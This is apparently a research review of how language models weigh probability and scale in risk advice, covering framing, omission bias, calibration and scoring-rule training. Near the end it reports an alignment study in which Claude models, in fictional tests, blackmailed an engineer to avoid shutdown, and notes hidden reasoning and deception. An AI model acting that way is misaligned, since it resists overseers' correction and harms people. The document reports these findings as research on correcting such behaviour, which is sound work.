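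All the models were good at distinguishing emergencies from other cases. Given one random patient of each kind, they would assign the higher probability to the emergency at least 95% of the time. But ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught between 94% and 100%, with false alarms for 12% to 28%.

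The researchers then stated in the prompt how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds, whatever the ratio.

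Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their advice in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. When told that a miss was 100 times as bad, they behaved as if the ratio were smaller. Scope neglect would produce this weak response to the stated size of a harm, but the models may also have partly disregarded the instruction because following it would send nearly everyone to hospital.

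Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals, but their results only partly support this. By default, every model they tested, including GPT-5-mini, had the opposite preference, treating a missed emergency as worse than a false alarm. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, which a different threshold cannot explain. Its hidden instructions may have caused the difference, but the version in the earlier study is no longer available to test.

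The estimated thresholds also depend on the probabilities the models stated, and most models were poorly calibrated. A model that underestimates every probability will look very cautious if it sends patients to emergency care at an estimated 5%, even if the true probability is 30%. A hospital can correct for this by testing the model on patients whose needs are already known and choosing the threshold that works best. Nobody has a set of known cases for engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would be only as reliable as the model's uncorrected estimate.

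The prompt in these tests also gave the models a lot of help. It included the cost of each mistake, a statement that the model had training in decision analysis, and an instruction to make the choice with the lowest expected cost. The results are good evidence that capable models can apply a cost ratio down to a threshold of about 1%. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary advice, since few patients with a worrying symptom will say how many needless hospital visits they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Without that information, the advice depends on the model's own defaults, which varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

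### The same odds worded as a gain or a loss

When a question doesn't specify the possible losses, its wording can change the answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, someone is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this "will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario also has a neutral version, and each version appears with four probabilities from 20% to 80%, making 2,880 prompts in total.

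Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini, 33% for GPT-5 and between 21% and 33% for the other five.

Models switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from uncertain on the gain version to no on the loss version, followed by a change from yes to uncertain. The loss wording therefore made the advice about one step more cautious. Models also rated the same action 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale when they read the loss version. People who read the models' explanations without knowing which version had produced them noticed a shift of about the same size.

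Randomness doesn't explain the changes. When the researchers reworded a sample of the questions in more natural language and sent each one three times, answers to different versions disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for answers to the same version.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. Someone who writes that there is a 40% chance of failure is probably more worried than someone who writes that there is a 60% chance of success, and a good adviser might respond to that worry. The scenarios also leave out information the decision depends on, such as the size of the payoff. If failure would lose the whole investment, a 60% chance of success is an excellent bet when the start-up would repay the money tenfold, but a terrible one when it would repay only 10% more than was invested. "Uncertain" is arguably the best answer to most of these questions, and the fault is that models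 stopped giving it when the wording changed.

The researchers tried two remedies on three of the models:

| Version of the question | Answers that differed between gain and loss |
|---|---|
| Natural language | 34.2% |
| With an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| With both probabilities stated in one standard sentence | 6.7% |

The second remedy removed far more of the changes than the first, partly because its standard sentence makes the gain and loss versions the same prompt. That sentence gives the chance of a positive outcome and then the chance of no positive outcome. The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation would produce. The result confirms that rewriting the odds removes the effect, and a company could do this automatically before a model answers. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that the advice gets better.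 The first remedy better tests whether a model can disregard differences in wording, and it removed only about a third of the changes.

None of the probabilities was below 20%, so the benchmark doesn't test whether "a 1 in 100,000 chance that the dam will fail" and "a 99.999% chance that it will hold" would lead to different advice. The loss wording raised the risk ratings least when success was most likely, by 0.11 points at an 80% chance of success compared with 0.54 at 20%. That is mildly reassuring about rare failures, but the effect could be different at 99.999%.

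### Holding ground and gaining it

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for a similar effect in questions about war, business and sport. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Payne collected 2,550 decisions from five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

Every scenario offered the same three options in different words. The safe option was certain to gain half a point of whatever was at stake, such as territory or market share. The middle option had a 50% chance of gaining one point, and the boldest had a 25% chance of gaining two. In the border dispute, the three options were negotiating, matching the other state's forces and launching a full military operation.

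The models chose to match the other side's forces in 74.8% of cases when the prompt described a threat to their country's territory, and in 32.5% when it described an opportunity to gain territory. The table shows how often they took the safe option in each English scenario.

| Scenario | Safe option, facing a loss | Safe option, facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% |
| Disputed islands | 24% | 55% |
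| Trade route | 88% | 82% |
| Company merger | 66% | 62% |
| Change of career | 87% | 42% |
| Championship game | 8% | 89% |

Payne writes in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones, but the largest effect by far was in the championship game. Losses did not always lead models to take more risk. In the career scenario, models played safe when their field was declining and took more risk when it was growing.

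All three options have an expected value of half a point, so no choice was wrong, and a model that calculated correctly would have to choose on some other basis. The tie makes the experiment very sensitive to wording, but the experiment can't show whether wording would also outweigh a real difference in expected value. A fairer test of judgement would make negotiation worth twice as much as matching, to see whether the threat still produced a military response.

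The two versions of each scenario also differ in their facts, whereas a framing effect, strictly defined, requires the same facts in different words. In the threatening version of the border dispute, the other state has occupied land that "rightfully" belongs to the model's country, while in the other version the dispute is a chance to expand. Many people would reasonably accept more risk to defend their own territory than to take someone else's. In the championship game, the team is tied in one version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other, where gambling is the only sensible strategy.

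Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice as a mathematical problem with no story. The effect vanished, and 396 of 400 answers rated the three options equal. When the prompt forced the models to pick one, they always chose the certain gain. Payne infers that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. That is likely, but o3's explanations suggest that the mathematical version also specified that every point had the same value, which makes indifference the only correct answer. In the stories, the models had to judge how much a piece of territory was worth.

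Models chose the full military operation only once in more than 700 answers to the three English scenarios about conflicts between states, and slightly more often when Payne translated the border dispute into French. This is somewhat reassuring, but failure in these scenarios meant only gaining nothing. The prompts mentioned no deaths, and a model that rarely escalates for two points of territory might act differently if its country faced destruction. All five models are also well over a year old.

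### A preference for doing nothing

Advice can favour one option for reasons unrelated to odds or outcomes. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models and 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to save water in a drought. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred harm from doing nothing to harm from acting.

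The gap is large in dilemmas that set self-interest against helping others. People chose the helpful option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The models would nearly always advise someone to stay in a hated job that helped others, but would only sometimes advise them to take one.

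Most of the models also tended to answer no, however the question was worded. Someone who asks whether to leave, then asks in a new conversation whether to stay, may be told no both times. In dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points for the four models, compared with 4.6 for people.

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model's omission bias, or preference for inaction, is defensible within limits. It is not defensible for a model to answer no both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain from the same action.

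Omission bias raises the level of risk at which a model advises acting to avoid a disaster. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so that evacuating is justified above a 1% risk. A model that counts harm caused by acting as ten times worse than the same harm caused by waiting would have a threshold of 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%, and would wrongly advise against evacuating at a 5% risk. The same bias would make a model too cautious about a risky experiment, where the safe option is to do nothing. The factor of ten is only an illustration, because Cheung and colleagues didn't vary probabilities.

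The biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the base model and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it is direct.

### When a rule settles the answer

One result contrasts with the many examples of advice shifting with the wording. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories affect decisions that a written rule should settle. In one of their nine scenarios, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rule requires at least 680, so the application should be denied. One version of the prompt adds a harrowing account of hardship and danger. Another adds a passage of about the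 same length on something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.

Across more than 16,000 responses from eight models, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The models usually changed their decision when the facts changed, as when the credit score rose to 700, so they weren't simply repeating one answer. DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned the emotional story every time, then dismissed it as irrelevant.

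The prompt had told the models to ignore such stories, but when Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the shift was still only 1.0 point. When they also removed the rules against personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Stories that another model wrote to be as persuasive as possible had no greater effect, but a one-line order to approve the request regardless worked on seven of the eight models.

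Chun and Elkins describe the effect as about 100 times smaller than in people, but the human figures come from other studies. Some of those studies were about jurors who had to disregard evidence they had already heard. Checking whether 672 is below 680 is much easier, and people might also do it well whatever story came with it.

This result differs from the others mainly in how much each question left for the model to decide. A credit score either meets the limit or it doesn't, which leaves no judgment for a sad story to influence. The gain and loss questions didn't specify how good success or how bad failure would be. In the border dispute, the options were tied. The donation prompts, where a child's story drew larger gifts from many models, gave no rule for how much to give. Triage has been tested both with and without a fixed rule. Chun and Elkins had models apply one, such as treating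 a patient urgently if blood oxygen falls below 92%, whereas Yamin and colleagues had them judge how likely an emergency was and whether that was likely enough.

The same boundary may also appear within the study. The average shift was 2.3 points in three scenarios with vaguer criteria, and 8.2 points in one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". Neither figure was statistically significant, so the pattern is not an established result, but it is worth testing in another experiment.

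The studies also changed different things. A model can ignore an emotional story because it is added to the question, but gain or loss wording is part of how the choice is described, so ignoring it doesn't leave a neutral description. To separate the two explanations, researchers could word the loan rule as a loss and add emotional stories to the question about the start-up. If the stories changed the advice about the start-up but the wording didn't change the loan decision, the openness of the question would explain the difference.

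Most decisions about catastrophes are of the open kind. An agency can write a rule in advance, such as evacuating when a river passes a certain height, and a model will probably apply it however frightening or calm the reports are. But the model will apply a bad rule just as steadily, and somebody still has to choose the height by weighing a small probability against a large loss.

### Whether people follow the advice

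Skewed advice can do harm because many people seem to follow it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% reported two weeks later that they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have meant to do the same thing anyway.

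People also seem poor at telling when to distrust a model. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but changed their minds just as much when the advice came from a model. In a second study, the model first gave either sensible or inappropriate advice on other questions, and it was equally persuasive afterwards in both cases. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

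This matters because users can't detect most of these biases from a single answer. Advice not to invest, backed by sensible points about risk, looks the same whether the model weighed the odds or reacted to the word "not". A user would have to ask the question both ways to find out, and few people do. But nobody has tested whether rewording a question to a model changes what the user then decides. A researcher on the omission bias study told Dolan that they had not examined how people react to the advice, and the persuasion experiments didn't involve emergencies. People may be more sceptical when a model tells them to leave their home, or they may have less time to question the advice.

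### One adviser for many people

Human advisers also make mistakes, but they usually don't all make the same one. Suppose 10,000 households below a dam ask whether to evacuate, and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly told to stay. If each asks a different adviser and the mistakes are independent, about 500 households will stay, and almost certainly between 400 and 600. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that they all leave and a 5% chance that they all stay. The expected number of households in danger is 500 in both cases, but rescuers who could reach 500 households could not reach 10,000, so the shared mistake is much worse.

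Real users would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they word their questions differently and models vary from run to run. But in an emergency, many people would paste in the same official warning, and thousands of answers could shift in the same direction depending on whether it gave the dam's chance of failing or of holding.

Financial advice already reaches people on this scale. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who found that following a model's advice would bring most people closer to the saving and spending that standard economics recommends. But MIT Sloan reports elsewhere that the models also told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. Following that advice would give a single household a needlessly hard year, and if millions followed it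 at once in a recession, the fall in spending could put other people out of work. No one has measured such an effect, and it would depend on how many of them would have cut back just as much without advice.

A border dispute may escalate if both governments ask a model for advice. Each would probably describe the territory as its own, and so as something it could lose. At the rates Payne found, and if the two answers were independent, both sides would send forces to match the other's in about 56% of disputes, compared with 11% if both described the territory as something to gain.

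Consulting a different company's model may not help much, because a second opinion is most useful when the second adviser makes different mistakes. The loss wording raised the risk ratings of all seven models in the gain and loss benchmark, all five of Payne's models took more risks when the border dispute threatened their territory, and omission bias appeared in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Asking the same model again with the odds worded the other way may reveal more than asking another company's model the same question.

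## Training models to weigh size and probability

Asking a model the same question in two ways can expose a skewed answer, but it doesn't change the model. To correct the model, developers would have to change its training, and which stage they should change depends on where the bias arises.

### Where the biases come from

The comparisons so far suggest that different biases arise at different stages of training. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B already responded weakly to sums of money, while only the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed omission bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models to find out more generally which stage biases come from.

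The researchers chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data is public. OLMo had been instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. Thirty of these came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

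If the fine-tuning data caused the biases, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on the same collection. To check this, the researchers grouped the models in different ways and calculated each grouping's silhouette score. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble the others in their group more than they resemble models outside it.

| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
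|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text caused this pattern. The fine-tuning only taught the models to imitate example answers, whereas developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

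Fine-tuning still played a large part. Before it, neither model showed much belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning on their usual data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model, so pretraining seems to have set that direction. But a developer who tested only the base model would have missed the bias.

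Developers can also add training between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles a model should follow, then fine-tuned them as usual. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they were trained on. Documents explaining why a disaster ten times larger deserves more attention might similarly train models to take size into account, though nobody seems to have tried this.

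### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To train a forecaster this way without waiting years, developers use questions whose answers are already known. The prompt contains only news from before some past date, and the model gives a probability. A program scores that probability against what happened, so no human rater has to judge whether the forecast sounds reasonable.

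The score should be a proper scoring rule, and a little algebra shows why the Brier score is one. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the model forecasts q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on the event. The other part of the expected penalty is zero when the forecast q equals the event's probability p, and positive otherwise. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

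The logarithmic penalty is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value is

−p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Only q = p satisfies that equation, so this score also rewards reporting the true probability.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 questions generated by a program. The table compares forecasts on 1,265 later questions. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups and averaged the gaps between each group's forecasts and how often the events happened.

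| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model narrowly beat o1, a much larger model from 2024, but the market was clearly better than both. Training on outcomes can evidently improve a forecaster's calibration as well as its accuracy.

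One version of the training taught the model to round small probabilities down to zero, even though the Brier score discourages this. The cause was GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in score by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and half of the model's answers are 0% and half are 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the answers of 0% score better by 0.01. If it does happen, the answers of 10% score better by 0.19, which is enough to make 10% the better answer on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so training pushes the model towards 0% nine times out of ten and towards 10% only once, equally hard each time.

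With this method, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model called the probability "almost zero" and answered 0.000. The share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues left out the division. A proper scoring rule therefore isn't enough if the training method distorts the rewards.

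### Confidence in an answer

Reinforcement learning can also damage calibration when a model learns to answer questions. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty for that confidence from the reward. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p, its expected reward is

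p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics problems.

| | Usual reward | With the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
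| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets of questions, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The last row shows how the model trained on HotpotQA did on unfamiliar questions. The base model had a calibration error of 0.40. Training with the usual reward increased that error, while training with the new reward roughly halved it to 0.21, which still means that stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The questions also had settled answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of wars or epidemics.

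The logarithmic score would not work in this combined reward because its penalty has no upper limit. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports 50% confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A forecaster who only estimates a probability doesn't face this problem, because there is no answer to choose.

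### Why rare disasters hardly affect the score

Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.1%. The table shows how much higher the expected penalty is for each forecast than for a forecast of 0.1%.

| Forecast | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

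Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% for an event with a 0.1% chance adds only 0.00008 to the expected penalty. Forecasting 60% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.01, about 120 times as much. Training on a mixture of questions therefore rewards better forecasts of close elections far more than it rewards distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Forecasting 0% for the 0.1% risk adds even less, so the score barely discourages rounding small risks down to zero, the habit that makes people ignore seat belts.

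The logarithmic score penalizes errors about small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty for the error about the disaster is about a third of its penalty for the error about the even chance. In the earlier pandemic example, a vivid story raised an estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the lower figure were true, the penalty for that mistake would be less than a millionth under the Brier score and about 0.0009 under the logarithmic score.

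But the logarithmic score also has drawbacks for catastrophes. Developers have to cap the penalty, because one infinite penalty would overwhelm everything else the model learned. Averaged over all outcomes, the score also penalizes a tenfold overestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. For a disaster that could kill millions, most people would probably want underestimates penalized more heavily, although repeated false alarms do harm too.

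In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) designed a proper scoring rule for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It stays finite when the estimate is zero, and has an adjustable setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With that setting at 2, and without the small adjustment that keeps the penalty finite at zero, the added penalty for a forecast q when the truth is p is

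ln(q/p) + p/q − 1

With this setting, the penalty is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, however rare the event is. Real estimates contain errors, and the setting determines which errors count most. When Parulekar and Liu compared methods of estimation, the best method depended on the setting, and methods that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were heavily penalized.

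They were estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular word or piece of a word, a probability they could check against a known value. Nobody knows the true probability of an engineered pandemic. A better scoring rule can increase the reward for getting such a probability right, but the model would still lack the outcomes it needs to learn it.

### Five scoring rules compared

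Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for forecasting the true probability, but training never reaches that probability exactly, so different rules can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B with each of five rules on the same 7,076 questions. The questions asked about events in politics, business, science and sport 7 to 90 days ahead.

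Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The other two rules came from the beta family, which can weight errors more heavily in some parts of the probability range. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The table gives the results on 965 new questions.

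| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the model, and their results differed little except for Beta(8,8). The model trained on the Brier score was slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The one trained on the logarithmic score gave steadier forecasts. Most of the comparison uses only one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three seeds, the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed.

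The experiment provides little evidence about rare disasters. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened. The researchers also treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating rewards, which capped the logarithmic penalty at 6.9. A model that answered 1 in 100,000 received the same reward as one that answered 1 in 1,000, so the reward did not train models to distinguish between the two.

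Beta(2,8) wouldn't solve this even without the limit. The weight it gives to errors is highest at a probability of 12.5% and falls to zero at 0%. If both rules have the same total weight, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the Brier score to errors at probabilities below about 1.5%. A rule that emphasizes low probabilities can therefore be worse than an ordinary one at the probabilities that matter for catastrophes.

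### Too few disasters to learn from

Checking a forecaster is as hard as training one. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance to each of 3,000 independent disasters and none of them happens. If 0.1% were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be about 5% (0.999^3000). Rates much above 0.1% are therefore unlikely, but a rate of 1 in a million would also fit the result. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 in the same way would take about 300,000 questions, far more than the 110,000 in the larger forecasting experiment.

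Researchers can collect more cases by combining different kinds of rare event, such as dam failures, bank failures and large earthquakes. If a model gives each event a 0.1% chance, about one in 1,000 should happen. But a model could pass this test and still be wrong about engineered pandemics, as the Jev model was about some conjunction problems. The events must also be fairly independent, because a thousand questions about banks may amount to one question about whether there will be a financial crisis.

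*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with testing models on past events. For example, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. One dataset included only questions that had been settled by January 2024, among them whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could be settled so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had problems of this kind.

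Searches limited to older pages can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A model using those results to forecast a pandemic would have a hint about where it might start. Models may also have been trained on information from after their official cutoff date, or on the human forecasts that researchers later compare them with.

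Questions that researchers write from old news reports have another bias, because news covers events that happened, such as a dam failing, much more than events that didn't. A model trained on such questions could learn that disasters are more common than they are. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues took precautions against several of these problems. They tested the model only on questions from after the training period, kept only those originally due to close by the time they built the dataset, and used another model to find news stories that gave away the answer. Even so, in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude that measurement is still one of the field's central limitations.

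A benchmark can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an election is even, picks a winner and bases every related forecast on that choice. Half the time, this produces an outstanding score. The gamble succeeds far more often with rare disasters. If a benchmark covers ten independent disasters, each with a 0.1% chance per year, a forecaster who always answers 0% will get a better Brier score than one who gives the true 0.1% in about 99 years out of 100.

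### Debiasing instructions and internal adjustments

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have also tried to correct finished models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four groups of biases, comparing prompts that encouraged a bias with prompts that warned against it.

| Group of biases | Example | Change with a warning |
|---|---|---|
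| Response | Choosing the first option in a list | 40.5% improvement |
| Social | Relying on a stereotype when the facts are unclear | 5.9% improvement |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of its place in a comparison | About 1% worse |
| Judgement | Estimating too high after seeing an irrelevant high number | 4.4% worse |

The warning helped most with the simplest problem, the order of a list, which a model can ignore once a prompt mentions it. A warning about misleading examples doesn't provide the right estimate. For the judgement group, "accuracy" meant giving the same answer as without the misleading information, so the 4.4% fall shows that the warning did not restore the models' original answers, which may not have been correct.

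Judging by the donation and framing experiments, warning a model about a bias seems to help less than giving it a calculation to do or removing the misleading feature.

Huang and colleagues also adjusted the internal activity of Llama and Qwen directly. They recorded the models' activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) while it read prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, v. While the model was answering, they subtracted a multiple of that direction from its activations h:

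new h = h − αv

A larger α makes a stronger adjustment. The best settings reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers targeted judgement biases and 10.8 when they targeted information processing, so its loss of ability probably outweighed the reduction in bias.

The control experiments cast doubt on whether the adjustment acted on the biases specifically. Random directions also reduced bias, and the derived directions did only 1.6% better. A direction derived from one group of biases also worked about as well on another group. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases share some internal structure. A simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance makes a model respond less to many things in a prompt, including the misleading part. None of the four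 groups of biases in CogBias included availability or responses to the number of people harmed. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that a developer could find a direction for scope neglect and subtract it.

### Whether a correction carries over

A model can learn to pass a test without learning the principle behind it. A model trained on thousands of pairs of gambles until it always chose the higher expected payoff might still give the same advice about a dam above a village and a dam above a city. Training in mathematics seems to make models choose better between simple gambles, but the experiments that suggest this didn't test advice about disasters.

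The best evidence on this question comes from work on a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used extra training to try to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A quite different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, worked just as well. It needed only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for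 the examples that resembled the tests.

The two kinds of training differed more on separate automated audits of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the audit results, but training directly on the test situations did not. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour on the original test was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles.

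These results suggest a way to train a model to respond to scope. Developers could give it varied requests for advice rather than drilling it on gambles, with replies that explain when and why the number of people at risk matters. They could then test it on questions that mention the number only in passing. But the analogy is imperfect, because refusing to blackmail someone is a matter of following a principle, while weighing a 1 in 100,000 risk also requires a good estimate and some arithmetic. Kutasov and colleagues also studied only Anthropic's models and do not fully understand why their methods worked.

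Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic about how well such training carries over. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it considered the death toll or merely recognized a familiar kind of question.

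In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten common faults, including deception and flattery. The best corrections also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each of these faults already had good public benchmarks for the agents to work on. Scope neglect about catastrophes has none, so researchers may have to build one before they try to correct it.

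### What to train for

Even with a good benchmark, developers would have to decide what counts as the right answer. A model could recommend the option with the highest expected value, follow the user's attitude to risk, or state the probabilities and consequences and leave the choice to the user.

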